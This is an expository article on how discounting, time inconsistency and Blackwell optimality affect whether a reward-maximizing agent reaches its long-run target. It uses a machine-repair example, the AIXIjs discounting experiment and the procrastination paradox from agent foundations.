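# Discounting, short-term losses and whether an agent reaches its long-run target

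## What it means for an agent to reach a long-run target

Designers often build an artificial agent to achieve a distant result. A controller has to bring a reactor to its working temperature and hold it there, and a planning program has to get a robot back to its dock. The agent's long-run *target* is the state or set of states in which the designer wants the agent's world to end up. The agent, however, usually maximizes a sum of the rewards it collects along the way, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. There are good mathematical reasons for this discounting, but an agent can maximize its discounted sum and never reach the target. Control theorists, economists, computer scientists and researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is) have all encountered this problem, and they do not all mean the same thing by "converge" when they discuss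 it.

### Agents, policies and targets

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) describe in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. At each time step, the agent finds the world in some *state*, chooses an action and receives a number called the *reward*. The world then moves to its next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called a *policy*, which may give one action for each state or spread probability over several. Under a fixed policy, the world becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

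The target is a subset of the states. The model does not link it to the reward, so a designer who wants maximizing reward to lead the agent to the target has to arrange that. Control engineers usually minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards, which changes only the signs.

Most of what follows uses one small example. A machine has slipped out of adjustment. Each day, the agent either waits, which wastes 1 unit of money, or repairs the machine, which costs 12 units instead of that day's waste. Once repaired, the machine stays in adjustment permanently at no further cost. The target is the state "in adjustment".

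### Kinds of convergence

In the weakest sense, an agent reaches its target if the world enters the target set at some step, even if it then leaves, as an aircraft does when it flies over its airport. Usually the designer wants the world to enter the target and stay there, and Markov chain theory provides an exact test for this. A set of states is *closed* if the chain cannot leave it, and a *recurrent class* is a closed set whose states can all be reached from one another. Every finite chain ends up in some recurrent class, so the world eventually enters the target and stays there from every starting state exactly when all the recurrent classes lie inside the target. A closed set that contains no target states is called a *trap*.

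Control theorists also use a weaker guarantee called *practical stability*. The system settles within some distance of the target, and the designer can shrink that distance by tuning a parameter. For most purposes, it is good enough for a thermostat to hold a room within half a degree of 20 °C. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) reports a proof that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns its policy from rewards, typically guarantees only practical stability.

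When chance is involved, each of these claims can be made in stronger or weaker forms. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of reaching the target at each step and stays once it is there. The probability that it is still outside after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so the agent arrives *with probability one* and takes ten steps on average. This is weaker than arriving *in every run*, because no fixed number of steps guarantees arrival and an endless string of failures remains possible in principle. Convergence *on average* is weaker still. If half of all runs settle one metre to the left of the target and the other half settle one metre to the right, the average position is exactly on the target even though every run ends a metre away from it.

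Some designers want a statement about the whole population of runs. In *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026), the target is a probability distribution over states, and a theorem gives conditions under which the optimal policy brings the state distribution to that target. Individual runs may keep moving from state to state. The theorem assumes no discounting (γ = 1).

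### The discounted sum and the effective horizon

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. In the usual notation, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximizes the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the discounted sum of rewards is finite, even over an endless run. If no reward exceeds 1, the sum cannot exceed 1/(1−γ).

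The same number, 1/(1−γ), is the common rule of thumb for how far ahead the agent looks, its *effective horizon*. Finer measures use the share of the total weight held by all rewards from step n onwards, which is γⁿ, and set the horizon where that share falls to a chosen level. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* sets the level at one half and observes that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) leaves the level open, defining the horizon as the number of steps that holds all but a fraction ε of the weight. The measures differ by roughly a constant factor.

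| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 99% of the weight | Weight of a reward 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 | about 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 0.0066 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 0.61 |

Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect an agent's choices. At γ = 0.99, an agent will give up 1 unit now for a reward 500 steps away if the reward is larger than about 152. But a target whose benefits are modest and distant has almost no effect on its choices.

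Discounting can also be read exactly as a chance that the run ends. Suppose that rewards count in full but that after every step the run ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The run is still going after k steps with probability γᵏ, so a reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ in the expected total. The expected total therefore equals the discounted sum of an endless run, for every policy. An agent with γ = 0.99 plans as though each step had a 1% chance of being the last and the run would last about 100 steps on average. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) treats the discounted problem as one with a finite, random horizon, and the common label "infinite-horizon" as a mistake.

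The discount factor γ can be read as the probability that a process survives from one decision to the next. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies this reading to a process with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. In that case γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7, so γ ≈ 0.999998. With γ = 0.99, the same controller would plan for a plant expected to last about four days.

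Whether such haste is a fault depends on where the discount factor comes from. Dewanto and Gallagher call it inherent when it describes something in the environment, such as an interest rate or a real risk of shutdown, and artificial when the designer adds it to keep the sum of rewards finite. They also warn that a constant γ is a poor model of random endings when the risk of ending depends on what the agent does. One example is a robot that can break itself.

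The random ending also explains how a discounting agent behaves when it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and nothing otherwise. If the run stops on arrival at time T, the discounted return is γᵀ, which is the probability that a randomly ending run would have lasted that long. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that such an agent favours early success over likely success. Suppose one policy reaches the target at step 50 in 90% of runs, and another reaches it at step 5 in 60%. At γ = 0.99 the slow policy scores 0.54 and the fast one 0.57, so the agent chooses the policy that fails more often. At γ = 1 the score equals the probability of arrival. For runs of at most H steps, a γ of at least (1−ξ)^(1/H) keeps the score within ξ of that probability. With 50 steps and a tolerance of 0.05, that means γ ≥ 0.99898.

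### Average reward, detours and starting points

One way to avoid discounting is to maximize the *average reward*, the reward per step over an unlimited run. It is finite whenever rewards are bounded, and it is unaffected by rewards in any finite number of initial steps. In the machine example, waiting forever loses an average of 1 a day and repairing loses 0, so the agent repairs, and would do so even if the repair meant a one-time loss of 12 million. But waiting a thousand days before repairing also averages 0, so the agent has no reason to repair sooner. Dewanto and Gallagher call the average criterion "underselective" in such problems. A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, avoids this problem.

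The repair is also a simple case of *non-monotone progress*, which is movement toward a target during which the measured distance or score gets worse for a while. Many routes to a target involve such a loss, as when a robot lifts a ball over a barrier so that the ball can roll down to the valley floor. Discounting weighs against these routes because the early loss counts almost in full, while the later gain is discounted more.

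*Path dependence* is a separate difficulty, in which the final outcome depends on the starting point or on early events even when the objective is fixed. For example, a ball released near a ridge between two hollows settles in whichever hollow it first rolls towards. A designer who has seen the agent reach its target from one starting point has therefore learned little about whether it would do so from others.

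### Lyapunov functions

Watching runs can never cover every starting point, so control theorists use a method that goes back to work the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. For example, when a ball rolls in a bowl with some friction, its total energy, from height and motion together, is a better measure of progress than its distance from the bottom, which grows again each time the ball overshoots and climbs the far side. Friction only removes energy, so the total keeps falling until the ball lies still at the bottom. If the ball loses a fifth of its energy on each swing, less than 1% is left after 21 swings, wherever in the bowl it started.

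A *Lyapunov function* does for any system what energy does for the ball. It assigns each state x a number V(x) such that

- V is zero at the target,
- V is positive everywhere else, and
- V is lower after every step taken outside the target.

The drops in V must also not shrink toward zero while the system is still far from the target, as they do in the sequence 1 + 1/n, which falls forever but never gets below 1. If this condition holds as well, the system must converge, and we can know this without simulating any runs. A mathematical object like this, with conditions that can be checked and that guarantee arrival, is called a *certificate*. It holds for a particular set of starting states, the *region of attraction*, which for the ball is the inside of the bowl. Some certificates allow V to rise for a few steps as long as it falls over a longer stretch.

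The hard part is finding V. In mechanics, energy is a ready choice, but a fishery or a computer program has no obvious equivalent, and there is no general method for finding one.

### An algorithm that converges and a world that does not

In work on learning agents, "convergence" very often refers to the algorithm that computes the policy. Whether following the policy brings the world to the target is a separate question, and confusing the two is probably the most common mistake in the subject.

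*Value iteration* keeps a guess V(s) of the best discounted total reward obtainable from each state s. In each round, it replaces every guess with the best available value of "reward now plus γ times the expected guess for the next state", where γ is the discount factor. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after a round, because the round multiplies the difference by γ, and neither averaging over next states nor picking the best action can enlarge it. The true values are the only guesses that a round leaves unchanged, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, whatever the starting guesses.

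Suppose value iteration is run on the machine with γ = 0.9, starting from a guess of 0. Because the values are costs, each round takes the smaller of 12 (repair) and 1 + 0.9V (wait). The guesses for the state "out of adjustment" go 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10, which is the discounted cost of waiting forever. The error starts at 10 and shrinks by exactly a tenth each round, to 9, 8.1 and 7.29. The algorithm converges steadily, but since 10 is less than 12, the optimal policy is to wait, and the machine stays out of adjustment for good. Repair becomes optimal only when 1/(1−γ) exceeds 12, which requires a discount factor above 11/12, or about 0.917.

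Even with a good discount factor, an agent can miss its long-run target if the algorithm that computes its policy stops too early. At γ = 0.95 the optimal policy is to repair, but the computed policy switches from "wait" to "repair" only in round 18. A programmer who uses a common kind of stopping rule, such as stopping when successive guesses differ by less than 0.5, stops in round 15 and installs the policy that waits.

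Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026), in *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, study this problem for deterministic systems and remark that the literature often ignores what the final policy does to the system. They prove that, under their assumptions, a suitable stopping rule ends the algorithm after finitely many rounds with a policy that brings the system at least close to the target. How close depends on the rule's tolerance, and reaching the target itself requires further conditions. They also recall that with discounting, even exactly optimal policies are in general only practically stabilizing, with γ as the parameter to tune. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give an example where the exactly optimal controller leaves the system unstable, though only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12.

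The obvious remedy is to move γ towards 1, but this can slow convergence. Cutting the error to 1% takes up to 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 at γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher show the same trade-off in a learning algorithm, where higher discount factors slowed convergence and lower ones gave worse policies. At γ = 1 the argument that the error shrinks each round fails, though the algorithm may still work. In the machine example, the guesses rise 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 and stay there, with "repair" as the policy, because the target can be reached with a finite total loss and staying there adds none.

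### Optimizing systems

One can also ask the designer's question without a reward function. In *The ground of optimization*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way. The system includes both the agent and its surroundings. One of his examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with a blueprint and materials for a house. If somebody removes a few walls at night, the builders put them up again the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house.

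Under this definition, billiard balls in motion have no fixed target, because a nudge to one of them changes where they come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, since it does not return to its old orbit after a push. Nor does a bottle of water with a cap on, because a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. A ball in a valley meets the definition, and it does so more strongly with a robot programmed to move it to the bottom, since the robot can deal with barriers that would stop the ball alone. The robot also adds new ways to fail, because a small change to its code can stop it or give it another target. Flint treats this robustness as a matter of degree, measured by how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they may be.

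The target set is what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor, as Flint acknowledges, so the mathematics is not new. The phrase "tends to" in the definition does not distinguish between arriving in every run and arriving with probability one. The definition also treats every state as either inside the target or outside it, so it does not capture that some misses are worse than others. Any physical system eventually runs down, so Flint proposes requiring the behaviour only up to some time T. *Defining optimization*, a description of research problems in agent foundations, states that the field has no accepted formal definition of optimization yet.

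Even so, the definition handles value iteration well. Flint counts a computer running an optimization algorithm as an optimizing system in its own right, whose target set is the configurations in which its memory holds the correct answer. Value iteration qualifies because if one of its guesses is overwritten halfway through, later rounds correct the error. At γ = 0.9, the computer that plans for the machine therefore reliably reaches its target, a set of numbers in memory, but the machine and its agent together have no tendency to move towards "in adjustment".

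## A small reward now or a large one six steps later

A very small experiment shows how discounting can keep an agent from a distant reward it knows about and could easily reach. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) ran it in AIXIjs, a web-based simulator for learning agents, and described it in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. They gave their agent a complete and correct model of its environment, so ignorance cannot explain anything it does.

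At each step the agent has two actions. One moves it a step along a route that gives nothing until the sixth step, which gives 1,000 points and returns the agent to the start. The other gives 4 points immediately but also returns the agent to the start, so it loses any progress along the route. The long route averages about 167 points a step and the small reward averages 4, so if the designer's target is the end of the route, the agent should never take the small reward.

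### The results with geometric discounting

Geometric discounting, the ordinary kind, uses a constant discount factor γ. Lamont and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in increments of 0.1, running the agent for 200 time steps with each. With γ up to 0.4, the agent took the small reward every time and earned 792 points. With γ of 0.6 or more, it always followed the long route and earned 33,000. At 0.5, it switched erratically between the two.

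We can work out where the change should come. Over six steps, the long route brings 1,000γ⁵, because the reward for the sixth action lies five steps ahead of the first. Six small rewards bring 4(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵). Either way the agent is then back at the start, facing the same choice, so this comparison settles which policy is better over an endless run. The two sides are equal when

250γ⁵ = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵,

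which gives γ ≈ 0.36. If the large reward came one action later, the threshold would be about 0.44.

Most of the details in the paper indicate that the large reward comes on the sixth action, although the recorded results fit a threshold of γ = 0.44 better, since the agent was still short-sighted at 0.4. The environment's definition gives the large reward on the sixth move from the start. The total of 33,000 corresponds to 33 large rewards in 200 steps, and a seven-step route would have allowed only 28. The only contrary detail is a remark that the planner had to look at least seven steps ahead to find the large reward, which may only reflect how the software counts steps. An exact planner with γ = 0.4 should therefore have taken the long route, which is worth 10.2 points over six steps, compared with 6.6 for the small rewards.

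However, the planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which only estimates an action's value, by averaging many sampled continuations. At γ = 0.5, the two policies have values of 31.3 and 7.9. These are not close, although Lamont and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour there to similar values and a slightly inaccurate search. But the search formula divides values by the planning horizon times the range of rewards, here 10 × 1,000, and adds a bonus for actions it has sampled less. At γ = 0.4, the advantage of 3.6 points shrinks to 0.00036, while the bonus is still about 0.0004 when each action has received half of the 10,000 samples. The search therefore distinguishes poorly between the actions, and many of the continuations it averages leave the route before the sixth move. This probably accounts for the gap, though nobody seems to have checked by rerunning the experiment with a better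 search. In any case, a designer who calculates the necessary discount factor should leave a margin for the planner's errors.

### Time consistency

In these runs, Lamont and colleagues never found a geometric agent choosing an action that differed from what it had planned one step earlier. Other ways of discounting do not guarantee this consistency. *Hyperbolic* discounting, which economists often use to model people, gives a reward d steps ahead the weight 1/(1+κd)^β, where κ and β are positive constants. These weights fall steeply at first and then more slowly, so preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. For example, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after the 30 days have passed, they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. With κ = β = 1 and delays in days, the discounted values of the $110 and the $100 are 3.44 and 3.23 at first, and 55 and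 100 after 30 days.

An agent is *time-consistent* if it later still prefers the plan it made earlier. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) allow an agent to use a different list of weights at each age. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, at each age k, its weights on rewards from time k onwards are its original weights multiplied by some constant.

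One direction of the proof is easy, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which plan has the highest total. For the other direction, suppose the agent must choose between one reward at time 10 and another at time 11. Its choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights. If that ratio changes as the agent gets older, we can pick two rewards whose ratio lies between the old and new ratios of the weights, and the agent will prefer one reward at first and the other later.

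The economist Robert Strotz had already published a special case of this result in 1955. If the weights depend only on how far ahead a reward lies, geometric discounting is the only time-consistent kind. Two rewards that are 10 and 11 steps away are later 9 and 10 steps away, then 8 and 9, and so on. For the ratio of their weights to stay the same, each extra step of delay must reduce the weight by the same factor, γ.

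A time-consistent agent can still be impatient. With γ = 0.2, an agent plans to take the 4 points forever and follows that plan.

### Endless postponement

A time-inconsistent agent can do worse by failing to reach a target it always intends to reach. Suppose an agent faces the same choice but gives a reward d steps ahead the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+d)³, and only rewards up to the first large one count. If it starts on the route now, the large reward is five steps ahead and is worth 1,000/6³ = 4.63. If it takes 4 points first and starts on the next step, the total is 4 + 1,000/7³ = 6.92. Taking two small rewards before starting is worth 6.45, and taking small rewards forever is worth about 4.81. The best plan is therefore to take 4 points now and start on the next step.

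At the next step, the agent is back at the start with the same options at the same delays, so it ranks them the same way. It takes another 4 points and again plans to start on the step after, so it never starts. Counting the rewards that follow the first large one raises the figures but doesn't change which plan ranks first.

This cannot happen with geometric weights. If postponing once is better than starting now, then postponing twice is better than postponing once, because the second comparison is the first with everything multiplied by γ. A geometric agent that postpones at all therefore already plans to postpone forever.

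Lamont and colleagues recorded the hyperbolic pattern in their simulator. With κ = 1.8 and β = 1, the agent's plan at every step was 0111111000, where 0 means taking the small reward and 1 means moving along the route. (The final zeros appear because the planner looked only ten steps ahead.) The agent carried out only the first 0 of each plan, then made the same plan again. It did this for all 200 steps and earned 792 points.

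However, the printed formula and parameters do not produce this behaviour. With κ = 1.8 and β = 1, starting now is worth 1,000/10 = 100 points and postponing once is worth 4 + 1,000/11.8 ≈ 89, so the agent should start at once. The same is true for every κ they tried, from 1 to 3. They also report that the agent became far-sighted when κ was above 1.8, but under the formula a larger κ makes the agent more short-sighted, as Lattimore and Hutter point out. The experiment is good evidence that a planner can get stuck in this way, but a designer cannot use it to work out which parameters to avoid.

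Agents without hyperbolic discounting can also postpone forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts all rewards within two steps in full and ignores everything later. It can stop and collect a reward at any time, and the longer it waits, the more the reward grows, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent always sees a slightly better reward one step ahead, so it waits forever and collects nothing. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 would stop at the third step. Many game-playing programs also look a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter note that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because most games do not reward waiting like this. Postponement can also arise without discounting, when each agent in a chain trusts the next one to act.

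### What an inconsistent agent can do about it

Strotz distinguished three kinds of inconsistent agent. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) illustrates them with a smoker. The cost of quitting after s units of time grows as e^(s/2), and the smoker discounts it by a factor of 1/(1+s). Quitting one unit of time from now has the lowest discounted cost, about 82% of the cost of quitting immediately. A *naive* smoker recalculates at every moment, always plans to quit one unit of time later, and so never quits. A *pre-committed* smoker makes the plan once and binds later selves to it, for instance by signing a contract. A *sophisticated* smoker predicts how later selves will choose and looks for a plan that none of them will want to abandon.

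Lattimore and Hutter treat the sophisticated agent as a series of players in a game, one for each time step. They prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a plan from which no single player gains by deviating. For the agent that looks two steps ahead, there are two such plans. One stops at the first step and the other at the second, so the agent's foresight keeps it from waiting forever. But the plans bring different rewards, and the theory does not determine which one the agent will follow.

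Foresight does not help an agent choose 1,000 points later over 4 points now. With weights 1/(1+d)³, starting now is worth 4.63, but taking 4 points is worth at least 4.81, even if every later self also takes 4 points. A sophisticated agent therefore never starts either. Only a commitment that later selves cannot undo will get it to the end of the route.

Small inconsistencies are less dangerous. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, measured with the agent's original weights, is at most about the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors in a geometric scheme therefore do little harm. The same is true of cutting off planning at a fixed depth, if that depth is large enough.

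### A horizon that grows with age

*Power* discounting is time-consistent without being geometric. A reward that arrives at time t, counted from the beginning of the agent's life, has weight t^(−β). These weights never change, so the agent satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. At age t, a reward d steps ahead is worth (t/(t+d))^β times as much as the same reward now. This ratio approaches 1 as t grows, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age.

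At step 1, a power discounter with β = 3 has the same weights as the hyperbolic agent that never started. Both plan to take 4 points and then start at step 2.

| Plan | Value at step 1, both agents | Value at step 2, hyperbolic agent | Value at step 2, power agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at step 1 | 4.63 | – | – |
| Start at step 2 | 6.92 | 4.63 | 23.3 |
| Start at step 3 | 6.45 | 6.92 | 19.6 |
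| Never start | 4.81 | 4.81 | 6.5 |

At step 2 the hyperbolic agent prefers to start at step 3, but the power agent still prefers to start immediately. The power agent's later weights are its original weights multiplied by 8, so its ranking of the plans cannot change.

Lamont and colleagues ran a power discounter with β = 1.01. For about 100 steps it took only the small reward. Then it alternated between the long route and a few small rewards, and after about 150 steps it always followed the long route. It earned 15,412 points, which must be 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. Lamont and colleagues found no inconsistent actions.

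Here too the printed formula does not explain the timing. With β = 1.01, the large reward is worth about 164 points at step 1 and six small rewards are worth less than 10, so an exact planner would have taken the long route from the beginning. Lamont and colleagues had to adjust the search for this run because the weights shrink as the agent ages, and the search may have caused some of the delay. The general prediction, that a power discounter may ignore a distant reward when young and pursue it later, does not depend on this run. The later pursuit is useful to a designer only if the route is still open by then.

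### Discount factors close to 1

The threshold of 0.36 was easy to find because the problem has six states and an obvious pair of policies to compare. In larger finite problems, too, raising the discount factor eventually stops changing the agent's behaviour. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy, one that stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

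*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof that some policy stays best for every γ close enough to 1. If a policy always chooses the same action in the same state, its value in each state equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving them gives each value as a ratio of polynomials in γ. The difference between two such policies' values in a state is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many. The two policies can therefore swap places only finitely often as γ rises. Because there are finitely many policies and states, the swaps stop at some γ below 1, and the policy that is best just above that point remains best as γ approaches 1.

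The proof also shows that we can divide the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many ranges, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it (*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026). The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the expected sum of rewards. An agent that also dislikes uncertainty about the sum may have to change its policy as time passes. But *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) proves that in finite problems, a common model of such an agent has some optimal policy that stops changing after finitely many steps.

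As the discount factor γ rises, the better policy may change many times before it settles. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct problems with only two policies in which the better one changes any number of times, at any chosen discount factors. A designer who sees the right behaviour at γ = 0.9 therefore cannot assume it will persist at 0.95.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also define the *Blackwell discount factor*, the lowest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. It can be higher than the discount factor from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In one of their examples, the agent chooses once between three actions with discounted values 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third action also has a value of 1, so an algorithm that solves the problem at 3/4 may return the third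 action, which is worse than the first at every other discount factor above 1/2. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. They say that earlier work often confused the two numbers.

If we knew the Blackwell discount factor, we could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with any larger γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a bound that works for every finite problem whose rewards and probabilities are fractions. It is 1 − η, where

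η = 1 / (2 N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N), with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S · r · m^(2S) · 4^S.

Here S is the number of states, m is a common denominator for all the rewards and probabilities, and r is the size of the largest reward after multiplying by m. The formula comes from a theorem on how close two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can be. The polynomial that compares two policies always has a root at γ = 1, so any swap must happen at a γ at least η below 1.

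This bound has to cover the worst polynomial of a given size, and it is extremely close to 1 even for tiny problems. For the machine that costs 12 to repair and wastes 1 a day, S = 2, r = 12 and m = 1, so η is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The true Blackwell discount factor is 11/12. A designer who relied on the bound would give the agent an effective horizon of about 42 billion days, when any horizon over 12 days would be enough. For the six-state route with 1,000 points at the end, η is about 2 × 10⁻⁹³, so 1 − η rounds to 1 in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

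Grand-Clément and Petrik reply that the bound is still useful in theory. The number of digits needed to write η grows slowly enough with the size of the problem that linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. They expect that better bounds are possible, and *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) takes up this question. It also extends the bounds to two-player games. A bound that holds for every one-player problem obtained by fixing one player's policy also holds for the game.

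Every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximizes the average reward, but not every policy that maximizes the average reward is Blackwell-optimal. An average-reward agent can put off the long route, as it can the machine repair, for any finite time without lowering its average reward. A Blackwell-optimal agent starts the long route at once, because at discount factors close to 1 it loses more than 160 points for each step it waits.

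Neither criterion makes up for a badly chosen reward. If the route ended in a reward of 20 points instead of 1,000, it would average only 3.3 points a step, and even the most patient agent would take the 4 points forever.

### Problems in which patience never settles the choice

Blackwell's proof depends on the number of states and policies being finite. Wirth (1993), in *Convergence of the Value Functions of Discounted Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems*, gives a counterexample on the real line. A point moves to the right at a speed the controller chooses between 1 and 2. Stretches of the line that give a reward of 2 per unit of time alternate with stretches that give none, and the stretches get longer very quickly. For some discount rates, at least three quarters of the total weight falls on a rewarded stretch, and the discounted average is at least 1.5. For other, lower rates, the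 same share falls on an unrewarded stretch, and the average is at most 0.5. This alternation continues as the discount rate goes to zero, so the average never converges.

Suppose the controller could instead accept a steady income of 1 at the start. However patient it became, it would refuse at discount rates of the first kind and accept at those of the second. No policy is then optimal for all sufficiently low discount rates, so making the controller more patient never settles whether it will accept the income.

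Something similar can happen even with finitely many states. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) studies agents that prepare for the worst case within a set of possible transition probabilities. If that set has a sufficiently irregular boundary, the worst-case values can oscillate as γ approaches 1, and there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy. But when the uncertainty about each state and action is separate from the rest, there is always a policy that comes as close to optimal as one likes for all γ near enough to 1, and an exactly Blackwell-optimal policy exists for virtually all the uncertainty sets used in practice.

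For infinite state spaces, *Stochastic Optimal Policies When the Discount Rate Vanishes* (Nishimura and Stachurski, 2006) describes a theorem by the economist Prajit Dutta that applies to a standard class of problems when the starting state matters only a limited amount. The theorem compares the discounted reward the agent can earn from each state with what it can earn from a fixed reference state. If the advantage of starting elsewhere stays below a fixed bound as γ approaches 1, and the disadvantage of each state is also bounded, then any limit of the discounted-optimal policies maximizes the average reward. Nishimura and Stachurski verify the condition for a model of economic growth with random shocks by comparing two copies of the economy with different starting points. If the poorer copy can be expected to overtake the richer one within a limited time, starting richer can be worth only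 a limited amount.

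## A button that every agent leaves to the next

The hyperbolic agent never started its route because, at every step, it preferred to start one step later. An agent can also postpone forever because it is sure another agent will act. Researchers in agent foundations call this the *procrastination paradox*.

In this thought experiment, an endless line of agents, one for each day, shares a button. An agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Pressing has no downside, and a late press is as good as an early one. Every agent refrains if it can prove that a later agent will press, and presses otherwise. This rule looks harmless because an agent refrains only when its own press would add nothing.

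### Where the reasoning fails

Agent 1 can reason as follows.

1. Agent 2 follows the rule, so it either presses or has proved that a later agent will press.
2. Whatever agent 2 has proved is true.
3. Therefore agent 2 or a later agent will press.
4. This proves that a later agent will press, so agent 1 refrains.

Agent 2 can reason in the same way about agent 3, and so on down the line. Nobody presses, and every agent gets 0.

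The same reasoning works in a line of ten agents. No agent comes after agent 10, so it has to press. Agent 9 knows this and doesn't press, nor do the eight agents before it, and all ten get utility 1. In the endless line, agent 1 relies on a proof by agent 2, which relies on a proof by agent 3, and so on, but no agent has to press whatever the others do. The argument therefore has no base case, though line 2 of the argument obscures this.

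Designers still have a reason to want line 2. An AI system that improves itself will build successors, and because it cannot work out in advance everything a more capable successor will do, it needs some general reason to rely on the successor's conclusions. Weaver (2013) explains in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* why logic makes this difficult. A formal system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove "if A is provable here, then A" only when it can already prove A. Suppose a machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The machine can then infer that A is provable, but it has to check the proof line by line to conclude that A is true.

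Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to avoid this obstacle by giving each agent a different theory, with each theory proving that the next one is sound. But Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that their theories are unsound, though consistent.

### A press at no ordinary time

No other choice of theories would have helped. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. Suppose every theory in an infinite series includes Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, and proves the next theory sound. Then all of the theories have only nonstandard models.

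A *model* of a theory is a collection of objects for which everything the theory proves is true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the *standard* model of Peano arithmetic. A *nonstandard* model also contains further "numbers" that are larger than all of these. We can show that such models exist by adding a new symbol c to the axioms, with the statements c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof has finitely many lines, so it can use only finitely many of these statements, and those are all true if c stands for a large enough ordinary number. Therefore no proof can reach a contradiction. Every theory without contradictions has a model, and in any model of the extended theory, c is larger than every ordinary number.

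Some theories have only nonstandard models. Kurt Gödel showed that if arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. In that case, we can add the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" without causing a contradiction. The new theory implies that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. No ordinary number does, so the number is nonstandard in every model. An agent that reasoned with this theory could wait forever for a computer to find the proof.

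The button provides a proof of the theorem. Let agent 1 reason with theory T₁, agent 2 with T₂, and so on. Because each theory proves the next one sound, line 2 is now a theorem, and each agent can carry out the whole argument as a valid proof. Every agent therefore refrains. So every theory in the series proves that a later agent will press, although none does, and the ordinary numbers cannot be a model of a theory that proves something false about them. (The proof needs a formula of arithmetic that describes the whole series, but any series that a computer can generate has one.)

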